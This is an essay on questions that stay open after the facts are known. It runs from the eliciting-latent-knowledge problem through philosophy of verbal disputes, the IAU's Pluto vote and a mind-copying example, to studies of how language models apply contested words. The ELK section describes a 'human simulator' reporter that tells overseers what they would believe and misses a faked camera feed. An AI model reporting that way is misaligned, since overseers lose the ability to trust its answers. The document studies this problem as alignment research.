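# When answering an open factual question means choosing what matters

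## How a factual question can turn into a choice of values

Some questions stay open even when all the relevant facts are known. Two doctors can agree on the state of every organ in a patient on a ventilator and still disagree about whether the patient is dead. A question is indeterminate when the facts and the meanings of its words don't determine a single right answer. People have long settled such questions through law and custom, often without noticing that they were making a decision. The decision is harder to overlook when an AI system has to answer, because another system may use its yes or no directly to choose what to do.

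AI safety researchers encounter this issue in a problem that looks purely factual: how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. The problem is usually called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make powerful AI systems act as people intend.

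### The SmartVault

The example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and moving parts. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI system operates it instead. The system's central part is a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast footage that model rates highest.

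Some actions produce good footage but a bad outcome. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera, the owner still sees a diamond on its pedestal. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. In that sense, it has information about the theft that the owner lacks.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in cases they cannot follow.

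That hope can fail. To see why, suppose the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which some depend on others. The intended reporter, the "direct translator", converts the values the predictor has worked out into the human's variables. A "human simulator" instead uses only the footage and the actions to calculate what a person who saw them would believe. On the training cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give identical answers and training favours neither. But if the footage is a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

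Nobody has removed this difficulty since. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved two results about training an AI with feedback on its answers. If the evaluator's errors follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no errors during training but would make one on some case outside it, training may still produce an imitator, unless something else in the method favours the honest system. In their example, a model learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's accurate labels. Those labels don't determine whether the model has learned to detect faults or to predict the engineer, and the difference shows only on code whose faults the engineer would miss. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the same distinction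 and proposes training a language model under many strengths of oversight, so that users can then ask it for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would approve.

All of this work assumes that the direct translator has something definite to translate into. Friedl and colleagues make this explicit by assuming that each question picks out one variable and that the humans and the AI use the same list of variables.

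### When an AI divides the world differently

In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or system uses to describe the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when an AI system's ontology differs from ours. ARC regards the mapping between the two as the core difficulty of ELK.

In the simplest case, the mapping is almost mechanical. Suppose the owner distinguishes three possible locations for the diamond: inside the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. The predictor has no variable with these three values, but it has a record of what is at each point in space. A direct translator searches those points for the diamond and checks which of the owner's three descriptions covers its location. This gives the right answer even though the AI has never used the category "in a robber's pack".

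Other mismatches leave a goal's meaning unsettled. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagined an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum picture of the world, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, its goal has no definite meaning until somebody translates it. de Blanc tried an automatic translation on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five. An algorithm searched for the mapping that best preserved how the positions connect and what the agent sees at each. It matched the ends with the ends and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. This division didn't affect the goal, which concerned only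 the right-hand end. If the goal had been to stand on the second position from the left, the new middle position would have counted as roughly half a success, which no programmer had intended or ruled out.

Present evidence suggests that this kind of trouble is less common than the philosophy might imply. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise, and that different networks tend to arrive at similar ones. The paper also shows that when two agents make the same predictions with different internal variables, one agent's variable is sure to be recoverable from the other's if it meets two conditions: any single part of what they observe is enough to reveal its value, and once the value is known, the parts carry no further information about one another. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies,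 because every region has the same temperature and, given that temperature, the details of one region tell you nothing about the next. Without both conditions, translation may still work but is not guaranteed. The theorem is about recovering a value that one agent's concept already has, so it doesn't help where the human concept has no settled value for the case at hand.

### Unknown, unclear and indeterminate

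A reporter may be unable to answer yes or no for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry can help tell these reasons apart.

Sometimes a question has an answer, but we have no way to find it. Murder inquiries used to stall when the suspect had an identical twin. Then detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints, and they could settle some of these cases. Whether the diamond was stolen is unknown in the same way. The owner doesn't know, but the predictor's calculations contain the answer, and an honest reporter would give it to the owner.

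In other cases the question is unclear because a word in it has more than one meaning. "Child" can mean someone's offspring or a young person. If a speaker asks whether any children live in a house shared by a widow and her forty-year-old son, more evidence about the household would not help. A sensible reporter asks which meaning the speaker had in mind, and the speaker can say.

Neither evidence nor clarification can settle an indeterminate question. If someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, does that decapitate him? We may know everything about the injury, and the speaker may have no other meaning in mind that would decide the answer. In 1902, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed such uncertainty to the speaker's habits of language, which don't cover the case. We could decide that "decapitate" will from now on mean removing any head, but that would give the word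 a new meaning without answering the original question.

Questions about unfamiliar cases are especially likely to have no definite answer, since people develop criteria only where they have felt a need for them. John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories, and he thought the two men had exchanged bodies. In ordinary life a person's body and memories stay together, so past use of "same person" fits a rule based on bodies and a rule based on memories equally well. W. V. O. Quine, a twentieth-century philosopher who distrusted such thought experiments, thought there was no fact for Locke and his opponents to disagree about.

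But people can give up on a question too early. For example, a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, even though the question of where it begins may sound too vague to answer. Israel Scheffler, Quine's colleague, thought that we should never end an inquiry by appealing to meaning. Philosophers called epistemicists go further and hold that every borderline question has a correct answer that we cannot discover. If they are right, the decapitation question has a correct but unknown answer. That would hardly help someone building a reporter, because an answer that no inquiry can reach cannot serve as a training label.

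Research on ELK mostly sets aside indeterminate questions. Christiano and colleagues consider only "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was happening. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a LessWrong post responding to their report, similarly defines an objective question as one that has a yes-or-no answer in every case within some set. A question can therefore be objective over the cases people have met so far but stop being objective when a planner proposes something new.

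### Two plans for a thousand patients

Suppose a thousand patients are dying of the same disease. Plan A treats them, and 50 die. Plan B scans every patient's brain, destroys the bodies, and runs an exact copy of each mind on a computer. The copies remember the patients' lives, recognise their families and go on with their projects. An AI system's planner, the part that compares possible courses of action, is instructed to minimise deaths. It has an accurate forecast of what happens to every cell and circuit under both plans, and it must count the deaths in each.

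| | Deaths if copying is survival | Deaths if copying is not survival |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: treat | 50 | 50 |
| Plan B: scan, destroy, copy | 0 | 1,000 |
| Planner's choice | Plan B | Plan A |

The planner's choice depends on whether copying counts as survival, although the predicted events are the same in both columns. The same machines scan the same brains, a thousand bodies are gone, and a thousand copies are running. By contrast, discovering a fault that would make the scanner fail on a hundred patients would change the forecast, and people on both sides of the argument about copying would have to take it into account. The problem remains even with better medicine, because Plan B beats any treatment that loses even one patient if copying counts as survival, and is worse than any treatment that saves even one patient if it does not.

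A direct translator doesn't avoid this problem, because it still needs a rule for turning the predictor's detailed description into "alive" or "dead". One rule could be based on whether the body continues and another on whether the pattern of memory and character continues, and the two agree on every ordinary patient in the training data. The choice between the translator and the human simulator is similar, except that in the diamond case there was a fact that made one of the two reporters wrong. If survival by copying is indeterminate (Derek Parfit would have called the question "empty"), no such fact makes one of the two rules wrong.

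A probability measures uncertainty about which of two things is so, and it may be the wrong way to describe whether people survive copying. If the planner gave survival a probability of one half, Plan B would have 500 expected deaths and the planner would choose treatment; Plan B would be better only if the probability were above 95 per cent. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, examined a close parallel. A selfish man, Alpha, is about to enter a machine from which a person named Omega will emerge, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can invest a small sum now that will make Omega rich, or spend the money on a party. Williams scores the outcomes: if Alpha is Omega, investing is worth 100 and refusing 10; if he is not, investing is worth −100 and refusing −90. With an ordinary 50 per cent chance of survival, the averages are 0 for investing and −40 for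 refusing, so Alpha should invest. When survival is indeterminate, there is no agreed way to combine the four numbers.

Williams considers a cut-off, where Alpha invests once the prize is large enough. He argues that combining this with the view that identity is what matters in survival commits one to a disputed theory on which truth comes in degrees. He develops an alternative in which Alpha settles the matter arbitrarily and that choice then constrains his later ones. This may be tolerable for a man gambling with his own party money, but a planner with a thousand patients would be picking at random between two plans, one of which would kill all the patients on a view that many people hold.

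In practice somebody will have settled the question beforehand, knowingly or not. An engineer may write a definition of death into the planner, or the people who label the training data may mark copies as living patients. If no one considers copies, the reporter will still extend its rule to them in a way that depends on accidents of training. *Ontology identification*, another LessWrong article, describes the same problem with an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four others. The AI then learns that atoms have nuclei and that some carbon, carbon-14, has two extra neutrons. It can learn from chemistry how carbon-14 behaves, but not whether carbon-14 counts towards the goal. The article concludes that redefining a goal's terms in this way "decides a value-laden question".

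The planner's instruction, "Minimise deaths", also changes meaning with the rule for copies, though its wording stays the same. Under one rule the planner must preserve minds by whatever means, and under the other it must keep bodies alive. Whoever decides how the reporter answers what looks like a request for information therefore sets part of the planner's goal. This is value specification (telling an AI system what is good, bad or important), which most people would expect to happen where someone writes the goal.

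## Testing whether a dispute is about facts, words or values

Two people who disagree about whether something is a planet, a disease or a death may disagree about the facts, about what the word means, or about what should follow from using it. They may argue over the same sentence in each case, so the kind of dispute can be hard to identify. For example, astronomers who agreed on the relevant facts about Pluto still argued about what to call it. In August 2006, members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto.

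A verbal dispute is a disagreement that arises only because the parties use a word differently. The standard example comes from the American philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always facing him from the other side, and people disagree about whether he has gone round the squirrel. He has if "go round" means being to the north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means passing behind it. Once people separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

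### Barring the contested word

James resolved his case by supplying two definitions, but people often can't define the words they use. *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) describes a method that doesn't depend on definitions. The parties stop using the contested word and its synonyms, and try to state something they still disagree about. This disagreement has to be part of the original dispute, meaning roughly that settling it either way would settle the original question too. If they find such a disagreement, the dispute is not wholly verbal, and if they can't, it probably is.

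Suppose two jurors disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer. If they stop using the word "murderer", they can still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim, and evidence about the knife could settle that. Now suppose two astronomers disagree about whether Pluto is a planet. They agree that it orbits the Sun, is nearly round, and shares its region of space with many other bodies. If they stop using the word "planet", it is hard to find anything else about Pluto for them to disagree on.

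They might still disagree about whether astronomers should choose terms for their scientific usefulness or respect tradition, and settling that might settle what to call Pluto. Chalmers doesn't count such disagreements, because they affect the answer only through what "planet" should mean. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn about Pluto, but it means that people whose dispute is verbal by his test may still have something important to argue about.

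The result also depends on who is arguing. Philosophers disagree about whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything we do. Some disagree because they have different views on whether people in a deterministic world would be morally responsible for their actions. Others agree about how much responsibility people would have, and differ only over how much of it "free will" requires. Only the second group's dispute is verbal. Someone building an AI system therefore can't permanently label certain questions as verbal.

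Agreement can be verbal too, as when two people labelling training data both call a patient "alive" but mean different things by it.

### Splitting the word in two

When both parties can say what they mean, Chalmers recommends a shortcut that he calls the "subscript gambit". It replaces the contested word with two new ones, one for each definition, and asks whether the parties disagree about any sentence that contains them. For Pluto, the new words could be:

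- **planet₁**: a body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round and is not a moon;
- **planet₂**: a planet₁ that has also cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

People on both sides of the argument can accept that Pluto is a planet₁ and is not a planet₂. They can also agree that, under the classifications the IAU (2006) announced in *Result of the IAU Resolution Votes*, the Sun had eight planets₂ and at least eleven planets₁. The extra three were Pluto, the large asteroid Ceres, and 2003 UB313, a recent discovery with only a temporary name.

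For other words, splitting the term leaves a real disagreement. Let freedom₁ be the ability to do what one wants, and freedom₂ the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. Two philosophers who accept these definitions may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. That question matters to both of them, and they can discuss it without settling what "freedom" means.

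Somebody may accept every sentence about planets₁ and planets₂ and still ask which of them are really planets. Chalmers replies that only a question about usage remains. He imagines a prize that pays out only if the man went round the squirrel. The judges could decide whether to pay by studying how people use "go round". But if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on the exact location of one particle, studying usage would not tell anyone where the particle was.

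The planner's instruction to minimise deaths is like the prize, but existing usage of "death" doesn't cover copied patients, so the judges may have nothing to look up.

### When the words run out

Sometimes people can't restate a real disagreement because the language has no more basic words for it. Imagine a Kantian, who judges actions by whether they respect certain duties, and a consequentialist, who judges them by their results. They may agree about everything that happened when somebody told a lie, and disagree only about whether the lie was right. If we bar the word "right", they will use "ought" instead, but if we bar every moral word, they can't state their disagreement.

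Chalmers thinks they still disagree about something, and that the concept involved is too basic to explain in simpler terms. He calls such concepts "bedrock". Another candidate is consciousness. Two people might agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour but disagree about whether the mouse has experiences.

This complicates the test, because a dispute that people can't restate may be either verbal or bedrock. Chalmers admits he has no foolproof way to tell which. He thinks bedrock disputes are rare, and in ordinary cases he is surely right. If two people agree on every other fact about a vehicle and disagree about whether it is a car, they are arguing about a word. But philosophers disagree about the cases that matter most. Daniel Dennett, for instance, thought that once we know what a creature can notice, report and do, no real question about its consciousness is left. Parfit's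 "empty" questions about survival are also verbal only if "same person" is not a bedrock concept.

It helps to look at the last sentence on which the parties still disagree. If it contains a word such as "ought", "fair" or "worse", they probably disagree about values, and experiments or definitions are unlikely to settle the dispute.

### Are questions of identity and kind verbal in general?

Some philosophers have argued that whole classes of questions about what exists, what kind of thing something is, and whether it is the same thing as before are verbal or depend on the rules of our language. These views are called metaontological deflationism.

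The usual starting point is Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), which separates questions asked within a way of talking from questions about whether to talk that way. Once we have a language for physical things, we can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk, and answer by looking. Carnap called this an internal question. Whether physical things as a whole are real is an external question, and no observation could answer it. He thought it made sense only as a practical question about whether to keep using the language of physical things.

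Facts can influence our choice of language without forcing it. Carnap wrote that if a ball really did move out of a sealed box at a seance, it might be advisable to describe space with four coordinates instead of three. The choice also depends on what we want the language for, which can differ from person to person.

Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, makes a narrower claim, about physical objects that we can plainly see. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm held that, strictly speaking, no object survives the replacement of a part, so a chair with a new leg is not the same chair. Hirsch asks us to imagine a community in which everybody talks as Chisholm did. A sensible translator would conclude that these people use "same chair" in another sense, in which what they say is true, rather than that they are all mistaken about the furniture in front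 of them. Hirsch counts such a dispute as verbal if both sides come out right when we imagine each as a community with its own language.

He points out that most disputes fail this test. A friend of his claims that a ball lands at a much greater speed than it had when it was thrown. An experiment would make the friend take this back, and a community of people who talked like him would simply be ignorant of physics. The dispute over whether there is life on other planets also fails, because nobody has any idea how to translate the two sides so that both are right.

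Hirsch's position rests on a doctrine he calls quantifier variance, which holds that even "there exists" has several possible meanings, all equally good for describing the world. Suppose a world contains exactly two particles. A philosopher who thinks that any two objects make up a third will count three things, and one who thinks that particles never make up anything will count two. According to quantifier variance, each can be right in their own sense of "exists". Hirsch settles the dispute by ordinary usage because both sides claim to be speaking plain English, and in ordinary usage a chair with a new leg is still the same chair.

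Amie Thomasson's "easy ontology" also relies on the rules for using words. One example in *Truthmakers and Easy Ontology* (Thomasson 2020) begins with a table that has as many cups as saucers. It follows that the number of cups equals the number of saucers, and so, apparently, that numbers exist. In general, she holds that things of some kind exist if the conditions for applying the word for them are met. To find out whether there are tables, we need to know what counts as a table and look around the room. Thomasson treats questions about the nature of things similarly, by working out what the rules for a word imply, sometimes together with facts about the world. Flocke and Ritchie (2022) explain that, on this view, philosophers can still ask what our concepts mean and whether and how we should use them.

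In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Thomasson's *Ontology Made Easy* points out that some mathematical and moral knowledge may come from neither observation nor concepts. If so, Thomasson needs a further argument to show that questions about existence can be answered only in those two ways.

Appealing to existing usage also has a practical limit. Hirsch and Thomasson can do it for chairs and tables because people have talked about them for centuries. Where usage is absent or conflicting, it can't settle the question, and people have to make something like Carnap's practical decision.

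### Whether the world favours one division

Realists reply that some ways of dividing up the world are better than others, whatever anyone's purposes are. Sider (2009) defends this in *Ontological Realism* with two invented colour words. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue from then on, and "bleen" if it is blue before that date or green from then on. People who used these words could truly say that an emerald which stays green will change from grue to bleen on that date. Even if everything they said were true, they would still understand colour poorly. Sider says good concepts "carve nature at the joints", meaning they match a structure the world has independently of us.

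If one meaning of "there exists" matches the world's structure best, the dispute about the two particles has a right answer. Sider points out a difference between this dispute and ordinary verbal ones. If two people disagree about whether geese live by the bank because one means a river bank and the other a financial institution, both will accept a translation that makes this clear. The philosophers counting particles reject the translations that deflationists offer them, which Sider calls "hostile". He concedes, though, that disputants can be wrong about whether they are talking past each other. Sider has also suggested, against Hirsch, that our words may refer to whatever matches the world's structure, even if that makes much of what we ordinarily say false.

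By this standard the Pluto dispute still looks verbal, because astronomers on both sides can accept the translations into planet₁ and planet₂.

Sider's approach also allows for words with several equally good candidate meanings. Sider (2013), in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World*, gives the borders of Europe as an example. Suppose "Europe" is just the name of a certain region of the planet. Whether a village lies inside that region doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. But the name refers to that region because of history and politics, and many slightly different regions were physically just as good candidates for it. He thinks words from physics have no equally good alternative meanings. As Richardson (2022) explains the resulting test, "Do electrons repel one another?" is a substantive question, while "Is a water glass a cup?" is not, because it has several equally natural meanings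 that give different answers.

"Planet" seems closer to "cup" than to "electron". A body becomes round when its gravity overcomes the stiffness of its material, and it clears its neighbourhood through its effect on other bodies near its orbit. Both are real physical differences. A geologist might care more about roundness, and someone who studies orbits might care more about whether the neighbourhood is clear. Taylor (2023), in *Substantive Social Metaphysics*, proposes to define substantive questions by explanatory power, partly to make room for social categories. The two definitions may still be tied for Pluto, since each helps to explain different things. A realist can accept that. Sider himself suspects that certain debates about causation are merely verbal.

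### Disputes about how to use a word

People often keep arguing after they have agreed on the facts and distinguished the meanings of a word, because something they care about depends on which meaning is used. As Chalmers notes, what counts as "marriage" or "murder" may in some sense be a verbal matter, but the answer can change people's lives. Words can also matter outside the law. If a community decides that an act is "torture", its members are likely to condemn it more strongly.

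*Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) begins with a story from the philosopher R. M. Hare. A missionary arrives on an island of cannibals who, like him, use "good" as a general term of praise, but apply it to different people and actions. If "good" just describes whatever the speaker's group praises, the missionary and the cannibals could both be speaking the truth, even though they plainly disagree.

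Sundell and Plunkett argue in *Metalinguistic Negotiation* that speakers in many disputes are negotiating how to use a word, which concept to use, or how to make a vague term precise, rather than making conflicting claims about the world. In *Generics and Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett, Sterken and Sundell explain that speakers in a metalinguistic negotiation do this implicitly, instead of openly saying how we should use the word. Each side keeps using the word in the way it favours, so an outsider can easily mistake the exchange for an argument about facts.

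The subscripts can reveal such a negotiation. Suppose a law forbids torture, and two legislators disagree about whether keeping prisoners awake for a week is torture. They agree about what it does to the prisoners. Let torture₁ require severe physical pain, and let torture₂ also cover severe mental suffering. Both may agree that a week without sleep is torture₂ but not torture₁. If asked which of the two the law should forbid, they will disagree again, this time about how the state may treat prisoners.

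This result is a sign that the dispute is about values. The parties accept the same descriptions, and no fact about the world makes either definition correct, but they still disagree about which one should go into a rule. What the existing law means is a separate question, and courts have their own methods for answering it. People argue about the word "disease" in much the same way when a patient's claim to treatment depends on it.

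Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that a metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two editors can negotiate whether "data" is singular when only consistency is at stake, and two people who mean the same thing by "torture" can disagree about whether it is ever permissible. So even after showing that people are negotiating over a word, we still have to find out what depends on it. Plunkett and Sundell draw a more modest conclusion in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, which survives the objection. They conclude that genuine disagreement between two people doesn't prove that they mean the same thing by their words.

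### The vote on Pluto

The IAU's members voted in Prague on 24 August 2006, the last day of a meeting attended by more than 2,500 astronomers. Under the definition they adopted, a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". A body that meets the first two conditions but not the third, and is not a moon, is a "dwarf planet". Despite the name, the IAU treats dwarf planets as a separate class from planets.

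The members voted on four proposals:

| Proposal | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define "planet" so that eight bodies qualify | Not counted | Not counted | Passed by a large majority |
| Call those eight "classical planets" | 91 | Not counted | Failed |
| Classify Pluto as a dwarf planet and the prototype of a new class | 237 | 157 | Passed, with 17 abstentions |
| Call the new class "plutonian objects" | 183 | 186 | Failed |

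The resolution reads much like one of Carnap's practical decisions. According to its preamble, "planet" originally meant a wandering light in the sky, and astronomers' names for objects should reflect current understanding. No observation forced the members to include the third condition. But once they had adopted the definition, they could treat the status of other bodies largely as an internal question. The IAU had about a dozen candidates for dwarf planet on a watchlist, and further measurements could show whether they were round enough. It also planned a procedure for borderline cases.

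Chalmers thinks the dispute about Pluto was over whether the word "planet" should include it, given the word's scientific and cultural roles. He places this debate in what Peirce called "the ethics of terminology". The values involved were fairly mild, such as usefulness to researchers and respect for tradition, and nobody's life or liberty depended on the result.

Even so, some astronomers were angry. *Pluto Demoted*, Space.com's news story on the vote, reported that only 424 astronomers took part, about a sixth of those who attended the meeting. Alan Stern, who led the New Horizons mission, told Space.com that he was embarrassed for astronomy because less than 5 per cent of the world's astronomers had voted. He also thought the definition was bad on technical grounds and expected astronomers to overturn it. Others found it ambiguous. That October, the American Astronomical Society's Division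 for Planetary Sciences (2006) wrote in guidance for teachers that many astronomers were happy with the definitions, but that planetary scientists definitely did not all agree. It said some were protesting about how the IAU had drafted the resolutions and held the vote.

These complaints need different replies. Astronomers can make an ambiguous definition more precise, and they can study whether it groups similar bodies together. The complaint about turnout concerns who had the right to choose. It would make no sense if the members had been measuring Pluto's mass, because a measurement doesn't become more accurate when more people vote for it.

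## Reporting the underlying facts instead of a verdict

When a question is open, a reporter can describe the underlying facts without using the contested word, and leave the verdict to the people who asked. A verdict is a yes-or-no answer that applies a contested word to a case. The underlying facts are the more detailed facts that people can agree on even when they disagree about the verdict. For example, the astronomers who disagreed about whether Pluto is a planet could all have accepted a description of its orbit, its shape and the bodies near it.

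Reporting the underlying facts instead of a verdict doesn't make a reporter honest. A reporter that imitates its evaluators can imitate their beliefs about cells and cameras as easily as their beliefs about death. Even an honest reporter still has to know which facts to describe.

### Asking why a thing looks the same

In an appendix to their report on ELK, Christiano and colleagues discuss several borderline cases, including one where an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields. Its overseer asks whether a chair is the one they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI may not think in terms of chairs, but it should still answer yes if nothing has happened to this one. If somebody secretly swapped the chair for an identical one at 7:05, it would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nobody touched it.

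Suppose somebody replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. People can argue about whether it is still the same chair, as they have long argued about the ship of Theseus, whose planks were all replaced over the years. But "nothing happened to it" is as wrong here as it was for the swapped chair. The reporter can therefore set aside whether it is the same chair and explain why it looks the same. Either nothing happened, or somebody chose each new piece to match the old one. These are different events, so giving the wrong explanation is a factual mistake.

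The strawberry is a harder case, because people may not agree on what kind of thing it is. An AI has to put a strawberry on a plate, and builds one from scratch. Nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as "really" a strawberry, so Christiano and colleagues don't expect a reporter to determine whether this one does. They suggest asking where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier strawberry plant. We can follow this history back to an undisputed strawberry plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The object on the plate has no such history. Even if people couldn't understand how the AI made it, the reporter could answer that it came about in a way they couldn't understand, and the owner would know that nobody had picked it.

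In the last case, the overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern the overseers attribute to miasma. If a poisoner had made the same ten people ill, the reporter should answer no. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzier here, and that deciding what the reporter should do is a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning. Their preferred answer could also mislead overseers who tried to prevent the next outbreak by removing bad smells. The answer "something passed from one guest to another" would help them more, and it uses only words they already have.

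In each case the reporter traces a thing's causal history back to a point that nobody disputes. For Plan B, the plan to scan, destroy and copy a thousand patients, that point is a patient in bed before her scan. We can then ask why the copy talks like her. Normally a person talks as she did yesterday because she still has the same brain. Here a machine recorded and destroyed her brain, and a computer is running the recording. The method shows that something very unusual has happened, but people can agree on every step of the history and still disagree about whether she survived.

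### A report on Plan B

A good reporter might describe the plan like this:

> A machine will scan the brains of all 1,000 patients and record how the cells in each brain connect. The scan will destroy the brain, and the rest of the body will stop working. Treatment would have kept 950 of these bodies alive. Computers will then run one copy from each recording. A copy has the same pattern of connections as the patient's brain, but none of its matter. It runs only while the computers do, and the operators can pause it, alter it or start a second one. Each copy will recognise the patient's family, describe the patient's childhood in the first person and go back to the patient's unfinished work. If someone asks a copy whether it is the patient, it will almost always say yes. The recorded pattern produces this answer whether or not copying counts as survival, so the answer is not evidence either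 way. This forecast covers everything the copies will say and do, but it does not settle whether they will feel anything.

This description never states how many people die. Its last paragraph matters because some readers may take no view about identity but still reject Plan B on the ground that the copies feel nothing. If the reporter doesn't know whether the copies feel anything, it should list that question as open.

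The reporter can then add verdicts, as long as it gives the definition behind each one:

| Definition: a patient survives if... | Deaths under Plan A (treatment) | Deaths under Plan B, one copy each | Deaths under Plan B, two copies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bodily continuity:** the same living body goes on | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Psychological continuity:** someone later has the patient's memories and character, and has them because the patient did | 50 | 0 | 0 |
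| **Unbranched psychological continuity:** exactly one such person exists | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |

Some people favour the last definition because two copies would soon lead separate lives, and it is hard to see how both could be the patient. Under that definition, starting a second copy of everyone turns a plan with no deaths into one with a thousand. The number of copies makes no difference under the other two definitions, so a reporter working only from those might not have mentioned it.

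The table can't replace the description. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) recounts Parfit's view that psychological connections matter more than strict identity. Someone who shares that view could accept the figure of 1,000 in the bottom row and still not think the outcome as bad as a thousand ordinary deaths.

### What language models do with contested words

Current models often give a single verdict without a definition. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT, instead of reviewing each book by hand, to screen its library catalogue under a law against books that depict "sex acts". Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) discuss this case in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* and point out that the Bible is a borderline case under such a law, which a bare yes or no hides from the person who has to decide. The school may need a short explanation of why the book might or might not fall under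 the law. Models can sometimes tell that a question has several readings, but *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which used 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions, found that they rarely ask which one the user means.

A verdict without a definition can also depend on the wording of the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4's answers strongly favoured paying her, but only 17 per cent of the people who judged the case agreed.

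Fifteen models each judged 138 disputes under nine wordings, and a model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs. Some of the wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too. Without the four most disruptive wordings, the verdict still stayed the same only a third of the time. These were older models, and GPT-4 came closest to matching people's answers, so today's models may well be steadier.

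Models also disagree with one another. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether responses in real conversations obeyed 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only "humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent. The researchers then told every model to interpret the five most disputed rules in the same way, for example narrowly. This generally reduced disagreement, although the best approach varied from rule to rule.

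Gur-Arieh and colleagues doubt that agreement is the right goal. If every model interpreted "humanity's benefit" the same way, users would get consistent verdicts and have less reason to suspect that anyone had made a choice. This is a good objection to making models agree without showing the interpretation, but it is much weaker when the interpretation appears next to the verdict.

There is good evidence that models can apply a definition once they have it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a contract in which "Trademarks" means only the names on an attached list. A clause requires a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. Asked whether this includes a similar name that is not on the list, a model that saw only the clause answered wrongly, but it answered correctly after seeing the definition. On 1,244 simpler questions that gave a familiar word a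 new meaning, GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8 per cent of the time.

Where the definition comes from affects how accurately a model answers. On questions about invented workplace vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 70 per cent correctly with no definition, 97 per cent with the source's definition, and only 71 per cent with one it had written from general knowledge. When it was wrong, it often gave the same wrong answer every time, and its stated confidence did little to help identify the errors. On real contracts, which were harder, the source's definition corrected only about half of the mistakes. Anyone who wants a verdict on "death" should therefore supply the definition and still check how the model has applied it.

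### Choosing which facts to include

A complete description of Plan B would cover every cell in a thousand brains, and nobody could read it. Choosing what to leave out requires a view of what matters. One writer could say that all thousand patients' friendships and projects will carry on under Plan B, whereas treatment would cut short those of fifty patients. Another could say that a machine will destroy a thousand human bodies, 950 of which treatment would have saved. Both summaries would be accurate, but most readers could guess which plan each writer prefers.

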